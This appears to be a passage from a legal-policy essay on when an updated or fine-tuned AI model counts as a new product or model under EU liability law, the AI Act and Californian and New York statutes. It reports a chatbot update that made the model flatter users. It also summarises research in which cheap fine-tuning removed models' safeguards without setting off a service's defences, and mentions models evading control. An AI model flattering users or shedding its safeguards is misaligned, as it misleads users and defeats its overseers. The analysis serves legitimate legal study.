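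The wording of Article 4(18) favours comparison with the launch version, because it refers to the product's "original" performance and the "initial" risk assessment. The developer can reply that the article defines "a modification", in the singular, and that the hazard condition omits the word "original". But recital 40 of the European Union's Directive says that "the continuous learning of an AI system" can produce a substantial modification. Continuous learning consists of many tiny changes, so the recital would make little sense if only a single large change could count.

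A new product would then date from the update that took the chatbot past the threshold. Experts might disagree by a year or more about which update that was, but often they will not need to agree. For example, if a claimant sues in 2038 over a chatbot launched in 2027, the court only has to decide whether the chatbot passed the threshold in the previous ten years.

For regulators, CERRE suggests a periodic check on whether a series of smaller updates has added up to a substantial modification, though it warns that this would create extra work for companies. It suggests the check even though its series received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. A regulator needs to check on a schedule because it has to act before anyone is hurt, whereas a court can check once, for the particular version involved in the injury before it.

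A court can take the same approach when a developer splits a large change into ten small updates. If the tenth update completes a set of agent functions, the court can compare the updated product with the product at launch, regardless of how the developer divided the work.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update of 24 and 25 April 2025 is a harder case, because the developer expected a subtle change and tested for the wrong things. OpenAI says the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. They were meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can encourage flattery because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which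 had been limiting flattery.

The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy as the problem. Staff had discussed that risk for some time, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

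The 1985 Directive would govern an injury from that week. Under the 2024 Directive, the main dispute would be about performance, since GPT-4o was still a general-purpose chatbot. OpenAI could argue that its performance had held steady or improved on the usual measures. Those measures are too narrow for a product that people consult about personal problems. How a chatbot responds to someone who is angry or distressed is part of its performance, and the update changed this enough for users to notice within days.

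The update probably meets the other two conditions as well. OpenAI planned to retrain the model but did not expect this result. Its staff had discussed sycophancy, but that is not the same as a risk assessment that foresees a marked increase in it. The increase in risk is the easiest to show, because OpenAI itself linked the behaviour to concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky actions.

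An injured user would not need to win this argument to get compensation. The defect was in software under OpenAI's control, so the company could not escape liability by showing that it arose after GPT-4o's launch in 2024. OpenAI would also struggle to prove that nobody could have discovered the problem, because its own testers had partly noticed it.

The Directive does not say whether withdrawing an update restores the product's original date. If the same events happened around the change of law, a developer might release a chatbot in the summer of 2026, make it dangerously sycophantic with an update on 10 December and restore the old weights on 14 December. A user injured on 12 December can rely on the 2024 Directive if the update was a substantial modification. It is less clear which directive applies to a user injured by the restored version on 20 December. Restoring the old weights reduced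 the risk, so it was not itself a substantial modification. A literal reading of the recitals would therefore leave the product with its new date of 10 December, although its weights are identical to those from the summer. It seems more sensible to treat the restored version as the old product and apply the 1985 directive, because the new date belonged to the modified product, which is no longer in use.

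## What AI safety statutes count as one model

A court hearing a compensation claim can start from the version that injured someone, but a safety statute applies before anyone is hurt. Legislators must therefore decide in advance how much a developer can change a model before it owes a new test or document. The European Union attaches these duties to a model's whole lineage, while California and New York require a public report for each new model and each sufficiently changed version. Others have proposed attaching duties to a training process or to the company.

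### One pre-training run, one model

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and has stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Model M's training took thirty times that many.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, before and after release. The model's lifecycle starts with this run, which uses a large amount of data to build the model's general capabilities. Versions A, B and C and whatever the developer was using internally in March 2026 are therefore all the same model. Different rules apply when another company makes the changes.

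The developer must draw up technical documentation for each model and keep it current throughout the model's lifecycle. For a model with systemic risk, the developer must also assess and reduce the risks continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. Some duties start before the model exists, since the developer must estimate a training run's computation before the run begins and, if the estimate exceeds the threshold, notify the Commission within two weeks.

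This approach works best for a hazard that comes from pre-training, like Model M's. The developer can't treat a finding about version A as irrelevant to version B, or escape its duties by giving the next version a new name.

Treating a whole lineage as one model works badly when the law changes partway through it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Suppose a developer released the first version of a lineage in July 2025 and a far more capable one in November 2026. If both count as the same model, the new version also gets the extra time that legislators gave to older models.

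Three common techniques also blur the edges of a lineage:

- Distillation trains a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another.
- Quantisation stores the weights with less numerical precision.
- Merging combines the weights of several models into one set.

The European Commission gives quantisation, merging and distillation as reasons for reading "model" broadly, but the broad reading settles only the easy cases. If Model M has versions A and B, a quantised copy of B is still Model M, and so is a merger of A and B. A small model distilled from M is harder to classify, because it may contain none of M's weights. If it gets its general capabilities from M's outputs, it is reasonable to call it a later development of M. If it first had its own large pre-training run, which the Commission treats as the starting point of a model, that suggests it is a new model. A merger of weights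 from two separate pre-training runs has two starting points, so a cautious provider would keep both sets of documentation up to date.

The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines expressly do not apply to liability law.

### When a safety report goes out of date

A lineage can last for years, so the EU also needs a rule for when old safety evidence stops being good enough. The rule is in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which providers can sign as a way of showing that they comply with the Act. A signatory gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a Model Report that justifies why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to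 believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code's examples include these:

- Further training, new tools or more computation per answer have changed what the model can do or tends to do.
- People use the model differently, or have built it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- Researchers have developed much better tests, or have given reasons to think that the old assessment was wrong.

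A report can therefore go out of date even if the weights don't change. Under the Product Liability Directive, by contrast, publishing information about a hazard cannot turn version B into a new product.

If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish any update the change requires, and the full risk assessment behind that update, before releasing the change. It may reuse parts of earlier assessments that still hold. In other cases, it must finish the update and assessment within a reasonable time after learning of the problem.

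The developer must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months. The Code makes exceptions if nothing relevant has changed, if the developer will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model meets the Code's criteria for being "similarly safe or safer". This makes the developer look at the combined effect of many small updates, much like the periodic check CERRE proposed for substantial modifications.

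Suppose the developer of Model M signed the Code and delivered its first report on 1 June 2026. In September, it might decide that retraining for tone did not undermine its justification, and release version B without updating the report. If M is among its most capable models, it would owe an updated report by 1 December, because the retraining changed how the model tends to behave. The planned release of version C would not excuse the developer, because C was still 40 days away and is not another model under the lineage rule anyway.

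### California's "substantially modified version"

California's *SB 53*, as reproduced by GovBuddy (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The operation count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

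An update can therefore bring a model under the law. A model pre-trained with 9×10^25 operations and released in March is below the threshold. If its developer adds reinforcement learning with another 2×10^25 operations in September, the total is 1.1×10^26 and the September version is a frontier model, even if it keeps the same name.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report gives the release date, the intended uses, any restrictions on use and other basic facts. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can put all of this in a system card, which many developers already publish with a new model.

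Reporting by version is most useful when an update adds a new ability. The public gets a report on the new version by the day of its release, and researchers can compare it with the report on the previous version.

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified" but requires each large developer to explain in its own safety framework how it decides when a model is modified enough to need a report. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lawmakers removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The state's technology department will only recommend changes to three definitions, and "substantially modified" is not one of them.

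There is a decent argument for leaving the decision to developers. A fixed rule based on computation would miss changes that take little computation but have large effects, and the developer knows best what it changed. But two companies can then make the same change and only one will owe a report. Developers with revenue below the $500 million threshold don't need a framework, so they don't even have a published criterion of their own.

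A large developer must comply with its framework. If the framework requires a report for any new agent function, releasing version C without one breaks the law. But the developer can change the framework, and has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. On a reading that favors the developer, it could loosen the criterion on 9 January, release C without a report on 10 January and publish the new criterion on 8 February. The attorney general could reply that a developer cannot rely on a criterion it has not yet published, which seems the better reading of a transparency law.

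The phrase "new frontier model" leaves unclear which versions count as new. The clause on counting computation refers to changes to "a preceding foundation model", which could mean that every round of fine-tuning produces a new model. On that reading, every small update would need a report, and the legislature would have had no reason to mention substantially modified versions.

It is also unclear whether new tools modify a model. Suppose the developer had left the weights alone and connected them to email and payment software. Sun and colleagues limit the model to its trained parameters and architecture, so they would say that the AI system had changed but the model had not. SB 53, however, defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system", which could include the tools. This wider reading suits SB 53 better, since one of the risks it covers is a cyberattack that a model carries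 out without meaningful human oversight. Sun and colleagues trace most official definitions to work by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, whose later revisions made the confusion worse.

Looking only at the system can also be a mistake. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT because of how OpenAI had collected and processed personal data to train GPT-3.5. OpenAI got the service reinstated by adding disclosures, but Sun and colleagues point out that the data may have stayed in the model.

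SB 53's purpose probably limits which updates count. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, serious autonomous wrongdoing or a model that evades control. A developer will write its criterion with those risks in mind, but an update can greatly affect a chatbot's regular users without making a catastrophe more likely. For example, OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 would probably not have met such a criterion, although it probably would have been a substantial modification under the Product Liability Directive.

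Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), published six months after the law took effect, mentions no case of the attorney general seeking a penalty. Until there is such a case, the developers' own criteria are the best guide to what the phrase means in practice.

### New York from January 2027

New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. The amendments align the Act with California's law and take effect on 1 January 2027, nine days before the release of version C.

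The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same 10^26 threshold as SB 53, counts later training in the same way and requires a report for the same two events. It also leaves the definition of "substantially modified" to the developer's framework. But a new office in the state's financial regulator can make rules to implement the Act, so New York could define the phrase without new legislation. The maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A clear definition would be especially useful to a company that updates its model monthly if each unreported version counts as a separate violation.

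The original text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computation. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted if its own computation cost more than $5 million. The amended Act drops this distillation clause. If the developer of Model M now uses M's outputs to train a small model from scratch with 2×10^25 operations, it can argue in both states that the small model is below the threshold. The regulator would have to reply that distillation is a "material modification" of M, a strained description of training a different network. In the EU, the same small model would exceed the 10^25 threshold on its own.

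### Regulating the training recipe

Choi and colleagues note that many organisations routinely retrain their models, so the model a customer receives may be one that nobody tested. They define a "model recipe" as everything except chance that determines the result of training: the base model, the data, the training procedure and its settings, the software and the rules for randomness. Each set of weights is then a single sample from the recipe.

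One proposal would add a "recipe card" to the usual documentation. The organization training the model sets a minimum performance level and a maximum acceptable failure rate. It then runs the recipe many times, counts the failures, including runs it threw away, and calculates an upper limit for the true failure rate. If a recipe failed 5% of the time, the chance of 59 successful runs in a row would be 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. So 59 runs without a failure are just enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%.

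Current documentation falls far short of this. Choi and colleagues examined the documentation of 300 widely downloaded fine-tuned language models. The documentation included no failure rates, and it reported results from more than one run for only three models.

No AI safety statute discussed here uses the training recipe as its unit, but Choi and colleagues suggest that regulators could set acceptance criteria for recipes. This would suit a safety filter that is retrained every month, because the developer could use the recipe's failure rate to estimate how often retraining will produce a bad filter.

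The saving in paperwork is smaller than it looks, because each new dataset makes a new recipe. A service that fine-tunes a model for 5,000 customers on their own data has 5,000 recipes. A regulator might want to group similar recipes, but they can fail at very different rates. Choi and colleagues found that a recipe that never failed on one task failed in most runs after they adapted it to a related task.

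The method is infeasible for the largest models. Repeating Model M's training 59 times would take about 1.8×10^28 operations. The training recipe is also the wrong thing to examine after an injury, because the user interacted with one set of weights, and a low failure rate among models trained with it does not show that those weights were safe.

### Regulating the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 for regulating the companies that develop the most advanced AI rather than individual models. Parts of the Californian and New York laws already do this. A large developer's framework applies to all its frontier models and must cover matters that aren't specific to one version, such as how the company protects unreleased weights from theft and who in the company checks that staff follow the rules. New York also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating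 a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially.

Companies are also easier to count than models. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. A regulator can get to know fifteen companies well, but not hundreds of models with several versions each.

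A well-run company can still release a dangerous version, and revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with $50 million in annual revenue could use investors' money to train a model as large as M. California would require it to publish the basic transparency report, but not a framework or a summary of catastrophic risks.

A company that only buys M's weights seems to fall outside both states' definitions of a frontier developer, which cover those who have trained or started to train a frontier model. New York's 2025 text avoided this problem by making the buyer of the full intellectual property rights the responsible developer. The amended Act requires a new disclosure statement when a frontier model changes owner, but that duty applies only to large frontier developers, and the buyer may not be one.

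### When a registry needs a new entry

A government could track which models are in use by keeping a register of them. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers register every qualifying model before public deployment, with information on its size, training data, computation and test results. Other companies would be allowed to use only registered models. Developers would confirm or correct their entries twice a year.

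To limit paperwork, McKernon and colleagues would group models into families and let a developer maintain information only for the most capable model in each measurable respect. This would keep the register short, but once version C is better than version B in every measurable respect, the developer could stop updating B's information, even though business customers still use B and it has a known hazard.

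The timing also depends on what counts as a model. If C is a new member of M's family, the developer must register it before 10 January. If C is a change to an existing entry, the developer might not have to correct the entry until the next six-monthly check, and customers who looked up M in the meantime would read about a model without agent functions.

A better design would have one entry per lineage, with a dated line for each version in use. McKernon and colleagues describe a close precedent, the US medical device database, which records a unique identifier, product names, models and versions.

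### Version C under each rule

The table assumes that the developer has signed the EU Code, has revenue above $500 million and trained C to use its new tools.

| Unit | Is C new? | What the release requires |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage (EU guidelines and Code) | No, it is still Model M | A full risk assessment and an updated Model Report before 10 January, if the agent functions materially undermine the old justification |
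| Version (SB 53 and the RAISE Act) | Probably, but the developer's own criterion decides | A transparency report by 10 January |
| Recipe (Choi and colleagues' proposal) | Yes, because the training changed | A new recipe card |
| Company (frameworks and New York's disclosure statement) | The question does not arise | Nothing new, if the framework and the statement are current |
| Product (EU liability law) | Yes, if C is a separate product or an unforeseen substantial modification | No document, but the 2024 Directive governs injuries |

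The developer can therefore truthfully tell the AI Office that C is the same model as A and tell Californians that it is a substantially modified version. Neither statement decides whether C is a new product in liability law. An injured user could offer the Californian report as evidence that C's performance or purpose had changed, which is one of the Directive's three conditions. The developer would answer that it published the report as a precaution and that SB 53 has a different test. That is a fair answer about the legal label, but the report would still be evidence of the new abilities it describes in detail.

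The EU Model Report could help the developer instead. It must outline how the developer plans to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. If the June 2026 report mentioned agent functions, the developer could cite it to show that it had foreseen the change, which might keep C under the 1985 directive. The user could reply that the report deals with systemic risks and isn't the product's initial risk assessment.

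The rules differ more for version B, which did not change after September. Publishing the hazard on 15 October did not trigger a new transparency report in California, because the developer deployed nothing new. Under the EU Code, it would trigger an updated report on the whole lineage if the hazard is a systemic risk that the old assessment missed. The company-level rules would require the developer to follow whatever its framework promises. Under liability law, the most important fact may be that the developer left B unprotected until 20 January, at least in a negligence claim or a claim under the 2024 Directive.

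The rules can also let a developer discard evidence while users can still bring claims. Signatories of the Code must keep a model's documentation for at least ten years after they place the model on the market. If Model M is treated as a lineage, that period ends on 1 June 2036. If version C is a new product, its users can bring claims under the Directive until January 2037, or until 2052 for injuries that are slow to appear. A developer that deletes its files as soon as the Code allows could therefore have to defend version C without its testing records.

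## When someone else fine-tunes the model

Many companies fine-tune another company's model on their own data. A hospital group might train version B of Model M on its discharge letters, for example, and a software firm might train it to answer questions about tax. Such a company is a downstream modifier. If the fine-tuned model injures someone, the cause may be in the original weights, the later training or both.

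The modifier's regulatory duties under the EU's AI Act depend mainly on how much computation the change took, while its liability under the Product Liability Directive depends mainly on what the change did to the product.

### The one-third rule

The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than one third of the computation used to train the original model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that this threshold never applies to the original developer, whose later versions all count as the same model.

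Training Model M took 3×10^26 operations, so the threshold for fine-tuning M is a third of that, or 10^26 operations. A company that fine-tunes M with 10^21 operations uses 1/300,000 of the original computation, which is far below the threshold.

The Commission chose a fraction rather than a fixed number because training on a given amount of new data takes more computation with a large model than with a small one. If a modifier can neither find out nor estimate how much computation the original training took, the threshold is one third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3×10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and one third of 10^23 (about 3.3×10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

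For a model as large as M, the fallback threshold is one-thirtieth of the normal one. A company that trains M further with 10^25 operations becomes a new provider if it cannot find out M's size, but not if it knows. Companies that modify a model therefore have a good reason to ask the developer for its size.

A new provider's duties cover only its modification. It must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and public summary of training data need to cover only the data it added. However, if the original model has systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too. The new provider must then notify the Commission and take on the stricter duties, such as assessing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. The Commission's reason is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change those risks.

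The Commission accepts that few modifications may reach the threshold today but expects the number to grow. The threshold is only indicative, so a smaller change could still count as significant. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the phrase "significant change" is not specific and is assessed case by case.

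SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September, set a fixed threshold. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. A model fine-tuned with less computation would have been a "derivative", and the original developer's duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm would have extended to it. A company that fine-tuned M with 5×10^25 operations would have been responsible under SB 1047, but is below the EU's threshold. SB 53, which California enacted a year later, has no threshold for fine-tuning by others.

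### How little training it takes to weaken safeguards

The amount of computation used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to its effect on a model's safety. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which researchers cheaply undid models' safety training while largely preserving their abilities. One team did this to GPT-4 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service without triggering the service's defences. Another found that ordinary, harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards even if nobody intends it.

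Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model on one narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. A company that fine-tunes M with 10^21 operations could therefore weaken M's safeguards without noticing.

Fine-tuning can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite a study of techniques for improving models after their main training. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the computation of the original training. The Commission's threshold is more than thirty times that share.

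The 2023 and 2024 experiments on safeguards involved models that are now old, and newer safeguards may be more robust. Williams and colleagues also found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a modified model had harmed someone. They suggest this may be because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm, and because reporters rarely look into whether anyone had modified the model.

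### When the modifier becomes the manufacturer

Under Article 8(2) of the European Union's 2024 Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. The conditions for a substantial modification are the same as for a developer's own update, and none depends on the amount of computation used. A company that removes M's safeguards with 10^21 operations can therefore count as a manufacturer in court even though the Commission doesn't treat it as a provider.

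Recital 39, in the Council of the EU's text of the Directive, protects businesses that carry out repairs or other work short of a substantial modification. This would cover a consultant who fine-tunes a client's model to write dates in the right format, but it would not help most companies that sell a fine-tuned model. Under Article 4(10), a company is also a manufacturer if it develops a product, or if it presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name or trademark on one. A firm that builds a tax assistant on M and sells it under its own brand is therefore the manufacturer of that assistant, even if it never fine-tunes the model.

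In that case, M is a component of the assistant. Under Article 8(1), an injured person can claim from the maker of a defective component as well as from the maker of the finished product, if the component was integrated within the manufacturer's control and made the product defective. Article 11(1)(f) exempts the component maker from liability if it proves that the defect is due to the finished product's design or to instructions from its manufacturer.

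Article 12(2) lets a company agree by contract not to reclaim compensation from a small supplier. For example, a carmaker that buys a fine-tuned model from a start-up could make such an agreement. The agreement does not reduce what the injured person can claim.

In the United States, the original developer could argue that the fine-tuning was a substantial change, which would defeat a claim under section 402A. This argument is weaker if the developer could have foreseen the change. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, quote a 1995 Ohio decision that a maker's failure to guard against foreseeable misuse can be a design defect. A developer that has read the research on how fine-tuning can remove safeguards would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen their loss.

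### The developer's service and the downloaded copy

A company can fine-tune a model through the developer's service by uploading examples, which the developer's computers use to train the model. The new weights normally stay on the developer's servers. If the developer has published the original model's weights, the company can instead download a copy and train it on its own machines.

A developer that offers a fine-tuning service authorises the changes its customers make. Under Article 4(5), those changes are within the manufacturer's control, so Article 8(2) does not apply to the customer. The developer remains liable for the fine-tuned model, even if the defect arose after release. The AI Act may lead to a similar result. In a footnote, the European Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification, and gives fine-tuning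 through a developer's interface as an example. If the developer made it, the one-third rule does not apply.

The developer's best defence may be that the customer's training examples were "instructions" under Article 11(1)(f). Suppose a customer uploads 5,000 examples that recommend twice the safe dose of a drug. The developer can fairly say that it built what the customer ordered, like a brake supplier following a carmaker's drawings. The defence is much weaker if harmless examples reduced the model's safeguards as a side effect, because the customer did not ask for that and the developer was better placed to know it could happen.

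When someone fine-tunes downloaded weights, the original developer's liability depends largely on the licence. An open-source licence expressly allows anyone to modify the model, and Article 4(5) covers any modification that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to". Read literally, this would put every fine-tuned copy of an open model within the original developer's control. Article 8(2) would then almost never apply to open models, and the developer would be liable for modifications made by thousands of strangers.

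A court should require something closer to consent to the particular change. In an open-source licence, the developer mainly promises not to use its copyright to stop people from modifying the model, which is different from approving what they do with it. The Directive supports this reading, since it says a manufacturer doesn't consent to a connection merely by making it possible, though a licence goes further by giving written permission. If the licence forbids removing the safeguards, a company that removes them acts outside the developer's control on either reading.

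A developer may be liable for changes that someone else makes by fine-tuning a model it hosts, but not for the same changes to a model whose weights it has published. This gives developers an awkward incentive to publish weights rather than offer a supervised service. But a developer that hosts the model can inspect the training data, test the fine-tuned model and switch it off, so it makes sense to hold that developer responsible for more.

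### Can part of a neural network be unaffected?

Under Article 11(1)(g), someone who has become a manufacturer by modifying a product is not liable if they prove that the defect relates to a part the modification did not affect. Recital 39 explains this as a fair division of risk in an economy where people repair and upgrade old products. If a workshop gives a washing machine a more powerful motor and the old door lock then fails, the workshop can avoid liability by proving that the new motor did not affect the lock.

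A neural network has no obvious equivalent of the door lock. Full fine-tuning can alter every weight slightly, and the same weights contribute to answers on many subjects. Other methods leave the original weights unchanged and train small new modules. A modifier using one of these methods could say the original network is untouched, but every answer now depends on the original weights and the new modules together. If "part" meant a set of weights, two companies could produce the same dangerous behaviour and only the one that trained new modules would have the defence.

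The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has a more flexible rule for cybersecurity duties. Someone who substantially modifies a digital product is responsible for the affected part, or for the whole product if the change affects its overall cybersecurity. By analogy, fine-tuning that weakens a model's refusals in general would affect the entire model.

Hacker and Holweg would assign liability by comparing how the original and modified models behave. If only the modified model produces the harmful output, the modifier alone would be liable. If the original already produces it in a statistically significant number of cases, the original developer would be liable, and if the modification made an existing risk worse, both might be. They assume that the original developer gave adequate instructions and no longer controls the modified model, so their scheme fits downloaded weights better than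 a fine-tuning service.

This is the most workable way to apply Article 11(1)(g) to a neural network. A behaviour can arguably count as a "part of the product" because the Directive covers software, whose parts need not be physical. The modifier has to prove its case, which may be impossible if the developer has retired the original version. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository of unmodified models so that modified versions can be compared with the originals. If a developer did not deposit its model, courts would presume that the original was defective, though this would need new legislation.

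Even a perfect comparison of the model before and after fine-tuning would not always show whether the hazard changed. Suppose M gives a wrong drug dose in one of every 10,000 answers about medicines, and a company fine-tunes it into a dosing assistant for nurses without changing that rate. The company has exposed patients to an error that M already made, so a court should not treat the hazard as unaffected just because the error rate stayed the same.

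### Should a new provider also be a new manufacturer?

Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that becomes a new provider under the AI Act should automatically count as a new manufacturer under the Directive. The Directive refers courts first to product safety law, where both the General Product Safety Regulation, which covers consumer products, and the AI Act might apply to AI. Hacker and Holweg conclude that the AI Act's definition also applies to liability because the Act is the more specific of the two.

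Recital 13 of the Directive, which Lexaris reproduces, gives them some support. It calls for treating software developers as manufacturers and expressly includes AI system providers as the AI Act defines them. Matching the two categories would also let a company assess a planned change once and know its position under both laws.

They do not think the Commission's threshold is enough to identify new providers. Under their own test, a company also becomes one if "consequence scanning", a structured review of what could go wrong and for whom, reveals major risks. They sort common modifications as follows:

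| Modification | Usual result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt or customised chatbot | Insubstantial | A major new risk, such as a prompt that asks for hate speech |
| Letting the model look up documents | Insubstantial | Very sensitive sources, such as nuclear safety files |
| Light fine-tuning | Insubstantial | Signs of wider misbehaviour or increased risk |
| Fine-tuning on biased or risky data | Substantial | Extensive evidence that the risk has not changed |
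| Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | Substantial | Tests showing that the risk has not changed |
| Removing safeguards by altering weights | Substantial | Compelling measures to reduce the risk |
| Distillation | New model | Nothing |

This sorting is more useful than a computation threshold because it takes account of what the modifier taught the model. It is least convincing for light fine-tuning. Hacker and Holweg themselves cite evidence that very small amounts of training can have broad effects, so a modifier needs to test the result before calling the change insubstantial.

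There are stronger objections to matching provider and manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg apply the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification to general-purpose models only by analogy, because these models have no initial conformity assessment. A court that rejects the analogy would apply the Directive's own conditions instead.

The Commission's final guidelines also exclude liability law, though Hacker and Holweg discuss an earlier draft. If a court used the one-third rule to identify manufacturers, almost no company that fine-tunes a model would qualify under Article 8(2), however dangerous the result. Hacker and Holweg's broader test would avoid this, but the Commission has not adopted it. A court that used their test could therefore treat a company as a new provider when the regulator does not, which is the inconsistency Hacker and Holweg wanted to remove.

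The two laws also use different criteria. If a company used 1.2×10^26 operations to teach M several rare languages, the Commission would want to know about the training data, but the company may not have altered a hazard, which the Directive requires. Conversely, a small amount of fine-tuning could make a companion chatbot encourage self-harm without creating a systemic risk.

Hacker and Holweg would also treat a change as insubstantial if it reduces several risks and increases only one, provided that the reduced risks matter most for the system's purpose. Under the Directive's conditions, one new hazard is enough to make a change substantial. The Directive's rule is better for compensation, because the injured person was harmed by the risk that increased.

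If a company counts as a new provider, a court could reasonably take that as evidence that it is also a manufacturer. But the court should not conclude that a company isn't a manufacturer because it is below the Commission's threshold.

### Who should prevent the harm?

Williams and colleagues compare two ways for legislators to make fine-tuned models safer: duties on modifiers and duties on the original developer.

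The main argument for regulating modifiers is that they can undo what the law requires the original developer to do. If the law covers only the original developer, a regulator may be unable to intervene when another company strips out a model's safeguards. A developer could even set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the law forbids the developer to do.

But modifiers are many and varied. The model-sharing site Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models by early 2025, many of which seem to be modified versions of others. A start-up may not be able to afford elaborate safety tests, or know enough about the original model to notice or repair the damage its fine-tuning caused. Regulators would also struggle to check on so many companies.

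Hacker and Holweg argue on economic grounds for placing duties on the original developer, because one company can then act at the source instead of a thousand acting downstream. Williams and colleagues write that the law could require the developer to test its model after likely kinds of fine-tuning, vet customers, monitor their training data, and leave a safety margin for changes it cannot predict. Many developers already do some of this.

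Such duties could make developers so cautious that they forbid useful modifications or store their customers' data longer than necessary. Most of these controls are also impractical once anyone can download the weights. For an open model, the developer's most important duty would therefore come before publication, when it can still test how dangerous the model is without its safeguards and decide not to release it.

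Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance now and, whenever legislators regulate original developers, duties for those developers. They would add duties for modifiers only if modified models cause enough harm despite those measures. These duties would apply to a company that changes a regulated model and either knowingly weakens its safeguards significantly or has other reason to believe the risk has become unacceptable. The company would have to register and show either that the risk is acceptable or that it has dealt with the risk.

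Heavy use of computation could be one such reason. Williams and colleagues suggest starting at 10% of the threshold that brings original models under regulation. With the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations, that would be 10^24, a hundredth of the Commission's threshold for M. This is still a thousand times the 10^21 operations in the example, so what the company knew would usually matter more.

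This order is sensible, but the legal test depends heavily on what a company knows. A company that accidentally weakens a model's safeguards and never tests the result might have no duties at all. Requiring a basic safety test before a company sells a fine-tuned version of a regulated model would close much of that gap at a modest cost.

### A fine-tuned copy of version B

Suppose the injured user of version B was instead using an assistant that another company had built by fine-tuning B with 10^21 operations. The company first sold the assistant under its own name on 15 December 2026. The hazard comes from M's pre-training, and the fine-tuning neither increased nor reduced it.

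| Question | Fine-tuned through the developer's service | Fine-tuned from downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Is the company a new provider under the one-third rule? | No | No |
| Is the company a manufacturer? | Yes, of the assistant it sells | Yes, of the assistant it sells |
| Can it plead that the hazard is in an unaffected part? | No, because Article 8(2) does not apply | Perhaps, if the fine-tuning was a substantial modification |
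| Is the original developer responsible for the fine-tuning? | Yes, because it authorised the change | No, if an open licence is not consent |

The company's involvement helps the user. A claim over unmodified B would probably fall under the 1985 directive, but the assistant is a product first supplied after 8 December 2026, so the 2024 Directive governs his claim against the company. The company also cannot argue that nobody could have discovered the hazard, because researchers had published it 61 days before the assistant went on sale.

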